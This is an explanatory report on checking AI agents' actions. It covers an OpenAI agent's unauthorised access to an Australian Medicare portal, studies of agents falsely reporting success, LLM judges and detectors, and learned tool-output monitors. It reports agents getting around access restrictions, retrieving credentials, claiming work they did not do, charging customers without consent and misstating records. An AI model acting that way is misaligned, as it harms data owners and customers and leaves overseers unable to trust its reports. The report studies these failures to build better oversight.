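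The agent had difficulty finding the figure. The Medicare site denied its request for information, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, and the agent then got around the restriction. OpenAI says that the agent retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the site, but that it did not access individual patients' records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the access was unauthorised. The company does not say in its statement whether the agent found the figure or what answer it gave.

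The denial in this incident was an error signal, but web research agents have requests denied constantly, and this denial came while the restriction was still working. The accounts give no status codes for the later requests, which returned files. An alert on errors could have fired for the failed attempt and missed the successful access.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. With dates in Australian time, the main steps were these:

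- *19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. (18 June in the United States):* the agent opens the files.
- *By 12 August, 54 days later:* OpenAI's security team documents the incident. It was reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after OpenAI agents had attacked the Hugging Face platform in July.
- *10 September, 83 days after the access:* OpenAI emails a general address for security tips from the public.
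- *11 September:* Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep of that inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- *15 September:* the agency's security team confirms the weakness in the site.

The agency itself had not detected the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. OpenAI had no clear duty to report the access sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the government has since announced that it will make such reports mandatory.

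OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its staff. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he credits this monitoring with a warning to the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another improper access. That would be a large improvement on 83 days. But the statements do not define "unexpected" or give a false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot judge how the alarm would perform. OpenAI has also replaced live web access in these research environments with stored copies of pages, which reduces what an agent can do even if the alarm misses something.

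For a read, the check has to examine the data that came back. Under the proposed rule, the responses may contain only classes of data that the task needs. The question about medicines needed published aggregate statistics, but not unpublished statistics, program code, system settings, credentials or records about individuals.

OpenAI's statement lists activity on four Australian websites, which allows a rough trial of the rule:

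| Website | Data retrieved, by OpenAI's account | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | internal files, credentials, aggregate statistics | **flag** |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | application settings, job records and logs, website metadata | **flag** |
| Victorian Department of Health | reporting settings, aggregate survey statistics | **flag** for the settings; unknown for the statistics |
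| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | aggregate statistics, apparently public | pass |

The pass in the last row is correct for the returned data but doesn't account for failed attempts to get restricted data. OpenAI says that agents also tried to bypass access controls at the institute and failed. Because those attempts returned no restricted data, an expected-result check on returned data cannot detect them, but an ordinary error alert on repeated denials could.

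The harness could run this check on each response. Program code and credentials have recognisable forms, so a simple search finds many of them. Statistics are harder to check because a released table of medicine spending by district looks the same as an unreleased one, and only the agency knows which it is. OpenAI, which knew the task, had no complete list of what was public, and Services Australia, which knew what was public, had not been told the task. Services Australia could still have applied a cruder rule to any outsider reading its internal files, because no research question gives an outsider a reason to do so.

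Public information filed in an odd place would cause false alarms. An agency may put a spreadsheet in a folder called "internal" and then link to it from a press release, or publish a report on an old test server. A check that classifies files by their addresses would flag an agent for opening either one. A search for credentials would also cause false alarms, because programming documentation often contains sample passwords and many public websites routinely send a key to every visitor's browser.

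A specific declared purpose helps to sort these cases. It might allow "published statistics on medicine spending by district, from the agency's catalogue or pages that it links to", whereas "health research" could cover almost any file. The harness can then check a file with a suspicious address against the catalogue and the agency's public pages. If those pages link to the spreadsheet in the "internal" folder, the check passes. If the harness finds neither a link nor a catalogue entry, the result is unknown, and the agent should stop reading until somebody has asked the agency.

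Some results will stay unknown for a long time. In late September, three months after the access, OpenAI said it was still unclear how much of the Victorian health data should have been accessible, since that depended on the access policies of the state's health information agency. An automatic check in June could not have determined whether part of the access was a violation.

The same kind of declaration can allow reads that would otherwise look alarming. A security tester hired by an agency needs to read system settings and may come across credentials. The declaration should name the website, the classes of data, the dates and the person at the agency who consented. The owner of the data must give this consent, because the agent's operator cannot authorise access to somebody else's files.

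Checking every response takes resources, and Srikumar and Nguyen argue that recording every step of every agent is impractical. They point to network security, where companies save money by logging perhaps one packet of data in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for measuring traffic, but it would miss a single improper read 99.9% of the time. Their other example, which suits this problem better, is to run a simple test on everything and a resource-intensive analysis on whatever the test flags. For reads, the simple test could be the search for code and credentials, and the resource-intensive analysis could be the comparison with the agency's catalogue.

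### Records that the agent and the tool do not write

All three checks compare a record of what should have happened with a record of what did happen. The comparison loses most of its value if the agent or tool being checked writes either record. Lemkin's agent produced false reports, so a check that relied on them would have compared one fabricated record with another. With postmark-mcp, the agent's trace could be complete and accurate and still omit the stranger's address, because the harness received only what the connector returned.

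| Action | What should happen | What did happen | Not sufficient as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | freeze dates and change windows, written by the database's owner | the database's log of changes | the agent's report |
| Email | recipients recorded by the harness, plus the declared archive | the mail provider's log | the connector's reply |
| Read | declared purpose, plus the publisher's catalogue | responses recorded by the harness, and the website's access log | the agent's list of sources |

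Checking one record against another helps because separate records rarely contain the same mistake. If two records are each wrong in one case out of 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong in one case out of 10,000. But if the connector supplies both records, one line of malicious code can falsify both so that the check always passes.

A log is independent only if the agent's account cannot alter it. An agent with administrator rights to a database may be able to erase the log along with the data. The agent on the Medicare site wrote files there, so a log stored on the same machine would also have been at some risk. The usual protection is to copy each entry immediately to another machine where the agent has no account.

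The program that reads the log must also bypass the suspected tool. A company that fetched Postmark's log through postmark-mcp would receive whatever the package's author had programmed it to return. The program needs its own connection to Postmark and its own key, preferably one that can read the log but cannot send email. Snyk told users to replace every credential that had passed through the package, and a check that shared one of those credentials would have stopped working when it was replaced.

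The declarations need the same protection as the logs. If an agent can open a change window, add an archive address or rewrite its own purpose, it can make a harmful action pass without an alert. Lemkin's agent was told to show its changes before making them and did not, so a rule requiring it to register its own deletions would have depended on an agent that had already ignored a similar instruction. The harness should load the declaration before the task starts and give the agent no tool for editing it. Any request to change a declaration during a task should go to a person, who can treat the request itself as a high-risk action.

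The Medicare case shows why a second record is useful even when the first is fairly good. OpenAI's records of the agent's runs, which the agent did not write, were enough to uncover the access. But OpenAI reported no evidence in its 10 September email that the model had accessed credentials, then listed credentials among the things the model retrieved in its statement at the end of the month. The published accounts do not explain the change. A log kept by Services Australia, out of the agent's reach, could have helped settle which version was right if it recorded which files left the server and had been retained since June.

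## Agents that report success when nothing has changed

Records that an agent cannot alter also make it possible to measure how often its reports are false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared agents' claims with the state of the database in 9,876 customer-service runs and 1,879 runs with personal apps. The study concerns false successes, such as the refund that the shop's agent reported but never requested.

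### Comparing the claim with the database

The customer-service runs come from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline, a shop or a phone company while another language model plays the customer. At the end of each run, a program gives a reward of 1 if the final state of the simulated system matches the state the task requires, and 0 if it doesn't. Advani took runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs.

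Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, using two sets of search patterns. One set finds claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The other finds admissions of failure and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". A failed run counts as a false success if only the first set matches, as an honest failure if only the second matches, and as ambiguous if both or neither match. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. In a sample of 200 runs from the first two groups, human labels agreed with the patterns 91.5% of the time.

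These labels cover accurate reports of wrong actions as well as claims about actions that never happened. Suppose the shop's agent refunds $105 for the $25 scarf and says "your refund of $105 has been processed". The statement is true, but the database is not in the required state, so the run would count as a false success. The 616 runs therefore include some accurate reports of wrong actions, but Advani does not report how many. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in programming. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done". Every step had succeeded, but the agent had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking.

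The second benchmark, AppWorld, avoids the problem of wording. Its agents operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. A false success is a run marked "success" that fails the benchmark's tests of the final state. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they never wrote "fail", so their reports could not distinguish good runs from bad ones. Advani also excluded runs in which the agent stopped without writing anything. The remaining 1,879 runs all failed the tests.

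### How often agents claimed success

| tau2-bench domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Only the agent can change an airline booking or a shop order, but in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also operate the phone and check whether it works. If the agent says it has repaired the connection, the customer can reply that there is still no signal. Advani suggests that the customer's involvement suppresses false success, but treats this as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 false successes.

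The search patterns may explain part of the gap. Several match words about refunds, bookings and orders, and would miss a sentence such as "your data is working again". However, only 18% of the telecom failures were ambiguous. If all of those were false successes, the share would rise to 21%, still less than half the airline figure. A shop could try the same safeguard by sending each customer a confirmation produced directly from the payment record, to compare with the agent's message.

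The share of failures reported as successes also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Advani found that the model tended to reason about why an action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

On AppWorld, 75.8% of the selected failures were false successes. Those runs came from GPT-4-era models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), so the figure is no guide to the agents a company would use now.

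More recent models still overstate their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on five file-review tasks. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the harness recorded that the agent had not looked at every file it had to review, even though seeing a single line of a file counted as looking at it. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

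Models also seem to differ in how often they report their own failures. In the robot-arm tasks of *CodeActionBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly reported failure in 70.0% of its failed attempts, compared with 36.8% and 29.3% for two systems using Anthropic's Opus models. However, Astra failed only 20 times, and it claimed success in three of those attempts.

In a smaller test, a developer ran browser agents 160 times on four short tasks, using Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. After each run, a program compared the web page with a condition the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. The agents reported success in 91 failed runs and never reported failure. Another five runs reached the step limit without any report. An operator who read only the reports could not have told the 91 failures from the successes. In separate runs with a third model, the agent sometimes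 logged in, clicked "Logout", then cited the login link as evidence that it had logged in.

One person wrote, ran and checked the test, and nobody else has repeated it. The results also depended heavily on the task. Both models logged in correctly every time, but they failed 38 of 40 runs of a counting task. The agents did not always claim success. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

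### Why LLM judges missed it

A company that doesn't want to write a database check for every task may use an LLM judge to read the traces instead. Advani tested five judge models with five prompts each on about 300 tau2-bench runs. The best configuration, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an AUROC of 0.640 at telling false successes from true ones. This means that when given a random pair of one false and one true success, it rated the false one as more likely to be a failure about 64% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.488 on full traces, about the same as guessing. Adding the task's full specification to the prompt didn't solve the problem, as Sonnet reached 0.632 with it.

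Advani's explanation is that judges take confident closing language as proof of completion. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 points closer to "completed" than runs that ended with an admission of failure. Sonnet also scored best when Advani removed the agent's last message, improving on its 0.576 with the message included. Removing the message raised o3-mini's score by a similar amount, but only to 0.554. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 gained less, and DeepSeek-R1 got worse, so persuasive wording can't be the whole problem. A judge still has to work out from a long series of tool calls whether every required change took place.

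On AppWorld, where the judges received only a list of tool calls, the best AUROC was 0.537. Advani concludes that the judges took a long series of actions as a sign of completion. The score is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because every run in that test had failed and the score measured whether judges rated false successes as worse than honest failures. A judge that correctly answered "not completed" every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5. Advani also gives no figures for how the length of the series affected the judges' ratings.

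Another study of tau2-bench supports the main finding. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) built AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses an LLM judge to check whether the trace follows them. Its score for rules about the agent's responses predicted which runs had failed with an AUROC of 0.68. They note that a trace does not always reveal a mismatch in the database. When it doesn't, the judge lacks the evidence to detect the mismatch.

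Judges can do much better when the fault is visible in the trace and they have clear instructions. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk with a written procedure. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible, but the final reply stayed the same. A judge that received only the request and the reply could not distinguish such a run from the correct one. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs.

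These faults were much simpler than the failures in Advani's runs, because each was one deliberate change to a scripted sequence. The judge was also weak at checking the agent's claims, flagging only 9 of 50 cases in which Mohammadi added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. A smaller model with the same instructions flagged every correct run, so it would be useless for alerts. All these judges relied on the trace. A judge that also receives the results of extra database queries has evidence that the agent didn't choose.

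### A detector that counts words

Advani's alternative to a judge is much simpler. The detector lists the words and two-word phrases in the agent's closing message and gives each a number, *x*, which is higher if the phrase is frequent in that message and rare in others. Training on labelled runs gives each phrase a weight, *w*, positive if it tends to appear in false successes and negative if it tends to appear in true ones. In the simplest version, the detector adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability:

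*P*(false success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, also learned in training. A second version replaces the sum with a series of small decision trees. On tasks absent from the training data, the tree version reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the simple version 0.85. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

The labels came from closing messages too, so the detector might just have learned the search patterns. Advani tested for this circularity in three ways. Removing the 30 most influential phrases lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939. Training on the whole trace except the closing message still gave 0.924. The third test used AppWorld, where neither the labels nor the detector relied on the agent's prose, and the AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.95.

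These controls make simple copying of the patterns unlikely, but the detector could still have used other shortcuts. In the first test, runs of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, so the detector could learn which tasks often fail. The second score is about as high, which suggests it has the same weakness. On AppWorld, the detector had to separate false successes from honest failures, which the agent's own status field already does. The 0.95 therefore doesn't measure whether the detector could find false successes among true ones.

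When the tree version flagged 10% of the tau2-bench runs, its recall was 72% and its precision 50%. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs, 50 of them correctly, and miss 20 false successes. Advani recommends using it to choose which runs a person should examine, and says it is not precise enough to act alone.

Advani also reports that the detector found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge at the same flag rate, but this comparison is biased against the judge. Prevalence, the share of runs that are false successes, equals precision times flag rate, divided by recall. The printed figures imply that it was about 7% in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and by that measure the detector's lead is smaller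 but still clear, at 0.83 against 0.64.

The detector's performance fell when the domain changed. The simple version scored only 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or vice versa. Adding 50 labelled examples per class from the new domain raised the score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. The tree version got worse with the same examples, falling to 0.54. At the retail failure rate, a company would have to check nearly 1,000 runs against the database to find 100 false successes, so it needs a reliable state check before it can train the detector.

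The detector has learned which phrases and topics appear more often in failed runs. This can still be useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular refund went through. Suppose two of the shop's runs end with "Your refund of $25 has been processed", and only one customer has received the money. A detector that reads only the closing message must give both runs the same score.

The detector proved fragile in a rewriting test. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures so that they confidently claimed completion, without changing the tool calls or outcomes. This made all 50 false successes, but only 10 crossed the detector's threshold.

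A direct check of the state doesn't depend on the style of the agent's report. In one set of 56 trials without injected faults, *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) found that accepting the agents' reports produced 21 false completions, while checking the state when they reported left one.

### The right result by a forbidden route

A check of the final state can also miss cases where an agent reaches the required state by breaking the rules. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this "corrupt success". They studied runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and retail tasks in tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. A run that succeeded on tau-bench still counted as a success only if it passed six more tests. The agent had to follow company policy, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. It also had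 to describe the policy, the data and its own actions correctly.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one test. No longer counting these as successes lowered GPT-5's success rate in retail from 79% to 58%, and Mistral's from 68% to 16%. GPT-5 applied the tests as an LLM judge, and may have favoured its own runs. Cao and colleagues manually checked the 131 airline cases it had flagged and confirmed 124, which supports the judge's precision but does not show how many violations it missed.

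In one case that received full reward, a customer agreed to pay $69 for a cabin upgrade, but the agent charged $209 to a gift card. It had quoted the lower price without looking up the fare. The database check passed because the task required exactly that upgrade, paid with that gift card. In two other cases, the customer chose a certificate for the refund, the system rejected the certificate, and the agent used a gift card without asking again. These high-risk actions succeeded, but the agent should not have taken them without new consent. A harness could catch such actions by recording the amount and payment method the customer accepted and checking each payment request against that record before sending it.

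The agent's claim can also be false when the database is correct. A customer falsely said she was a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but still called her a "Gold member" in its note when it handed her to a human colleague. No record had changed, so the run received full reward, but the colleague might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to. Advani misses such cases by counting every rewarded run as a true success. The shop could prevent this one by having ordinary code copy the membership level from the profile into the note.

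Alerting on every broken rule would cause many false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found violations in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect rewards, but many were trivial. The most common violation across all the Claude runs was writing to the customer in the same message as a tool call. Strict rules about the order of steps have a similar problem. Mohammadi tried one that caught all 50 faults in which the agent had called the wrong tool, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. But when a real agent produced the runs, the rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the other rules had passed. For refunds, requiring an eligibility check before payment is safer than requiring a fixed sequence for the whole conversation.

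A check of the final state can also reject good work. In one airline task, the correct response was to refuse a cancellation and leave the database unchanged. GPT-5 refused, then offered to book the customer a new flight, which the policy allowed. She accepted, but the simulation ended before GPT-5 could make the booking, so the run received full reward. According to Cao and colleagues, completing the booking would have reduced the reward to zero, because the benchmark treated any change to the database as a failure. A shop whose postcondition allows no change except the refund would get the same false alarm whenever a customer returns a scarf and orders another in the same conversation.

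## Learning expected results from past tool responses

A check on the final state needs someone to write down what that state should be, and the airline benchmark shows how easily that person can overlook a legitimate result. A program can do part of this work by collecting a tool's past correct responses, finding properties they all share, and flagging any new response that lacks one. This is a learned check, an expected-result check inferred from past responses. It can also be wrong, because a future correct response may lack a property that all the past ones shared.

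Panthi and Abdelfattah published a system of this kind for AI agents, Outcome Monitors, in August 2026. It compares each response with earlier responses from the same tool, so it can detect wrong answers from the tool. It does not examine the agent's claims, and it has no record of what the user wanted. If the shop's agent refunds $105 for the $25 scarf, Stripe's reply has the same form as the reply to any correct $105 refund, so a learned check has nothing to flag.

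### From clean runs to a warning

Most of the experiments use ToolMaze, a public benchmark in which agents complete tasks of several steps with tools for things like weather, flights and shopping. The benchmark can corrupt a tool's result without producing an error, for example by making a price negative. Outcome Monitors works in four steps:

1. *Collect clean traces.* Panthi and Abdelfattah took runs of 400 ToolMaze workflows with no injected faults. They divided the workflows into five groups and tested each group with checks learned from the other four, so no workflow supplied its own checks.
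2. *Infer properties.* For each tool, a program goes through a fixed list of possible properties and keeps those that hold in every sample.
3. *Test each new result.* When a tool responds, the monitor runs all the checks learned for that tool. If they pass, the agent receives the response unchanged.
4. *Attach a warning.* If a check fails, the agent receives the original response with a note that names the violated property and lists tools to try next. The agent is free to ignore the note.

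In one run, a weather tool returned a temperature as text, although earlier responses had always contained a whole number. The warning gave the field, the expected type and the observed type. It also listed two tools: the same one, for a retry, and another weather service.

The program learns the following properties. The examples are illustrations.

| Property | Example | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
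| Required fields | every refund reply contains an amount | no minimum |
| Types | the amount is a whole number | no minimum |
| Echoed arguments | the flight number in the reply matches the one in the request | 2 pairs of request and reply |
| Positive values | a price is above zero | 3 numeric samples |
| Closed set of categories | the currency is USD, EUR or GBP | 4 text samples with at most 8 different values |
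| Linear relation | the price in cents is 100 times the price in dollars | 4 samples with at least 3 different values |
| Date order | a hotel guest's arrival is not later than the departure | 2 samples with readable dates |

The monitor treats a field as required if it appeared in every past response. It also flags fields that never appeared before and fields that explicitly report an error. To limit coincidental patterns, it learns categories only for fields with suitable names, such as "currency", and date order only for three fixed pairs of fields. For a linear relation, the monitor looks for constants *α* and *β* such that *y* = *αx* + *β* in every sample.

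The program learned the expected results in under two seconds, without calling a language model. It kept 15,041 of 15,551 candidate properties, counted across the five overlapping sets of checks.

The minimums are low, however, and some learned properties look like coincidences. One check that fired in the experiments linked a cart's subtotal to its number of items. Suppose a shop's sample contains four carts with one, two, two and three scarves at $25 each. The program learns that the subtotal is 25 times the number of items. A cart with one coat and one scarf has a subtotal of $105 instead of the predicted $50, so the monitor flags a correct result.

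*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, which reuses the learning program, estimates this risk simply. If a check has held on *n* clean examples, the estimated chance that it fails on the next correct response is 1/(*n* + 2). This is 25% after two examples, 17% after four and 1% after 98. None of the study's checks learned from ToolMaze had an estimate as low as 1%.

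### Daikon and web services

The method is older than language-model agents. *Dynamically discovering likely program invariants to support program evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) showed that software could infer a program's properties by recording what happened when the program ran. The paper's software, Daikon, rediscovered properties that programmers had already written down for some small test programs.

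*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes a later version of Daikon that tests for 75 kinds of property. In its simplest form, the procedure first assumes that every possible property holds, then discards each one that a sample contradicts and reports the rest. Daikon also calculates the probability that a property would appear by chance in random data, and leaves out properties for which this probability is too high. Outcome Monitors uses its fixed minimums instead of that calculation.

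A property can pass the chance test and still be false in general. Daikon once examined a program that stores objects in a stack and reported that no stored object was ever null, meaning empty. The program allowed null objects, but the tests had never stored one. Similarly, Daikon may report *x* > 0 only because no test used zero or a negative number. Such a property is useful to a programmer because it reveals a gap in the tests, but in a monitor that runs on live tools, it causes a false alarm the first time a legitimate null or zero appears.

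*AGORA* (2023) applied Daikon to the responses of web services, which are also what most agent tools return. In a trial on 11 operations from seven commercial services, 81.2% of the properties it reported were correct. Its checks caught about six in ten planted errors and revealed 11 real bugs in services including GitHub and YouTube. Testers can review the proposed checks and delete the wrong ones before using them, which is a sensible precaution given this error rate. Outcome Monitors uses its checks without such a review.

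### How many faults the checks caught

On ToolMaze's harder workflows, the learned checks flagged 79.6% of the hidden faults and 1.39% of the correct results. About 6% of the faults were in results the monitor had no learned check for, and it caught 84.5% of the rest.

An earlier version that relied only on the tools' published schemas flagged 55% of the faults and 18% of the correct results. The learned checks would flag about 1.4% of correct results. The comparison is only approximate because the schema figures come from an earlier test during development, but the gap in false positives is too large to dismiss.

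Both rates are for single tool results. An agent that makes many calls has many chances to trigger a false flag, so the share of correct runs with at least one false flag is higher than the false-flag rate for a single result.

ToolMaze's tools may be more regular than real ones, so Panthi and Abdelfattah also used 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public web tools. The program learned from 45 responses per tool and then tested held-out ones. In each of five runs, it flagged 41 to 65 of 6,860 held-out responses, or 0.80% on average. Nobody checked all the flags, so this figure doesn't measure the false-positive rate or how often these tools fail.

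Some flags were clearly justified. A flight-information tool had returned "invalid ident" in a response marked as successful, and a cryptocurrency price tool had returned an empty object. But previously unseen fields caused 62% of the recorded violations, and such fields are often harmless on a public web service. Checks on values and relations, such as whether prices are positive, caused only about 4%. All the flags came from 54 of the 427 tools, so an operator could remove many false alarms by correcting the checks for a few tools.

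### What agents did with the warnings

Outcome Monitors sends its warnings to the agent, so Panthi and Abdelfattah measured the effect of the warnings by counting completed tasks. They tested two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, with and without the monitor, on 80 workflows that contained hidden faults. The agents completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) without the monitor and 90 (28.1%) with it. In a separate test, MiniMax M3 improved by a similar amount, from 5 to 20 of 80 runs.

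The monitor helped even though agents with and without it were already instructed to consider whether tool results made sense. It also helped when the DeepSeek models had room for extended reasoning, raising completion from 27 to 55 of 160 runs. Still, agents with the monitor failed 230 of the 320 runs in the main experiment.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested the method on 180 ToolMaze workflows with seven openly available models. Agents with learned checks completed 30.5% of the runs with hidden faults, compared with 23.2% for agents that had only a checklist in their instructions. Agents completed 43.7% with a cruder method, in which the harness sent every call twice and used the second response. This worked better because some ToolMaze faults affect only the first call to a tool. Repeating every call might be fine for weather lookups,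 but repeating refund requests could pay customers twice.

The benefit also depends on whether the fault stops the agent from finishing. In a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah gave some orders an impossible status, and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 6 of 50 tasks without the monitor and 20 with it. When they made an order's payments disagree with its item total, the model completed 35 of 50 tasks both with and without the monitor. The monitor helped on nine of those tasks and hurt on nine others. Because they designed the faults so that the learned checks could detect them, the experiment tests how well the warnings work but not how well the detector finds faults.

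Control experiments showed that the warning helped because it listed alternative tools. In one, the harness attached the same general warning to every tool result, suspicious or not. The two DeepSeek models completed 29 of 114 runs with no warning, 30 with the warning alone, and 43 when the warning also listed other tools to try. In a separate comparison, a precise diagnosis of the fault did no better than a general caution, with 40 completed runs against 43.

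Another control varied where the general warning and the list appeared:

| Where the warning appeared | Completed runs, of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 26 |
| On the result that failed a check | 33 |
| Postponed to a later result that passed | 32 |
| On every result | 46 |

With so few runs, these experiments could easily miss a difference of less than about 18 percentage points, so good timing or a precise diagnosis could still help a little. Panthi and Abdelfattah report that they detected no loss from limiting the warnings to suspicious results, but warning everywhere has the better counts in this table. The detector clearly reduced the number of warnings, from about 600 per model to between 80 and 91.

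That reduction matters more if a person receives the warnings. An agent can easily read 600 notes, but an employee would soon stop reading them. A person may also need the diagnosis, although it made no measurable difference to the agents. Someone told only that a refund "may be unreliable" has to find the problem alone. The experiments did not test this.

High-risk actions may not have a list of alternative tools. ToolMaze provides substitutes for its tools in public files, but a company would have to write its own list, and the shop has only one way to return money to the customer's card. The list always includes the tool that produced the suspicious result, and in the main experiment agents retried that tool after 14% of the 484 warnings. For a refund, the list should instead include a tool that reads the payment record, so the agent can find out what happened before sending more money.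 In later experiments, agents often still reported a flagged value but stated less confidence in it.

### Faults modelled on real incidents

The learned checks may have done well on ToolMaze partly because its faults resemble the properties they test. For a harder evaluation, Panthi and Abdelfattah used eight types of fault based on Wu's five classes of silent failure. Whoever wrote the faults had access to the classes and sample tool results, but not to the kinds of property the monitor learns.

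The unchanged monitor flagged 35 of 76 faults (46%) in runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 34 of 75 in runs by V4 Pro. In the V4 Flash runs, its success depended heavily on where the fault was:

- *In structured values:* it flagged 25 of 30 faults, for instance when values had moved into the wrong fields.
- *Inside plausible text:* it flagged 6 of 27.
- *In neither group:* it flagged 4 of the remaining 19.

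The checks missed seven of ten cases in which an error page was delivered as content, a fault similar to the one behind the false Hugging Face crisis. A type check passes because the field should contain text and the error page is text. A learned check could set a maximum length or forbid the phrase "HTTP Error", but the monitor's list of properties includes neither.

The monitor also missed eight of nine faults that replaced one reference identifier with another. An agent that receives the wrong customer's identifier may then take a high-risk action, such as refunding the wrong customer or deleting the wrong record, and the next tool will carry out that request without error. The echo check can catch a substitution only if the reply should repeat an identifier from the request. When the agent looks up an identifier it does not yet have, the check has nothing to compare the reply with.

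The warnings did not raise the completion rate in this trial, where agents already completed about two thirds of the runs without them. But the injected fault still spread in some of the runs counted as complete. Panthi and Abdelfattah could trace the injected value in 122 runs without the monitor. It reached a later tool call or the final answer in at least 27 of them, and the benchmark counted 17 of those 27 as complete.

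Plausible wrong numbers can be even harder to detect. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, agents queried a catalogue for the number of records that matched several conditions, and faults made it return a wrong count that was still a positive whole number in the right field. The learned checks flagged 3.5% of the runs with faults and 6.2% of those without, so a flag was no evidence of a fault.

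### Warnings on correct results

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested the agents on 114 pairs of runs without faults, using the monitor in one run of each pair. The monitor issued 16 false warnings across 14 runs. Agents completed 74 runs in each condition, but in five pairs only the run with the monitor succeeded, and in another five only the run without it did. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but a false warning can also lead an agent to abandon a correct result, so false warnings can do harm even if the overall completion rate stays the same.

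How much this matters depends on how common faults are. Let *π* be the share of runs with a fault. At the pessimistic ends of the statistical intervals, the monitor adds 11.25 percentage points to completion in runs with faults and costs 5.26 points in runs without. The net effect is then

11.25*π* − 5.26(1 − *π*),

which is positive only if *π* is above about 0.32. With the average measured effects, the monitor never does net harm. Few companies would keep using tools that fail in a third of all runs, so in practice the case for the monitor depends on the cost to correct runs being close to the measured average of zero.

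The calculation treats all failed tasks as equally bad, but a false warning that leads an agent to repeat a payment is worse than one that leads it to repeat a search. Panthi and Abdelfattah write that their results do not establish safety for adversarial tools, privacy failures or irreversible actions. The faults in their tests changed only the text that the agent received, not the underlying data. The monitor also reads a response after the tool has acted, when a deletion or payment may already have taken effect.

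An adversarial tool can return a reply with all the expected properties, as the postmark-mcp connector probably did. If its replies stayed the same when the copying began, the malicious version would have passed checks learned from the harmless ones.

### When the past is a poor guide

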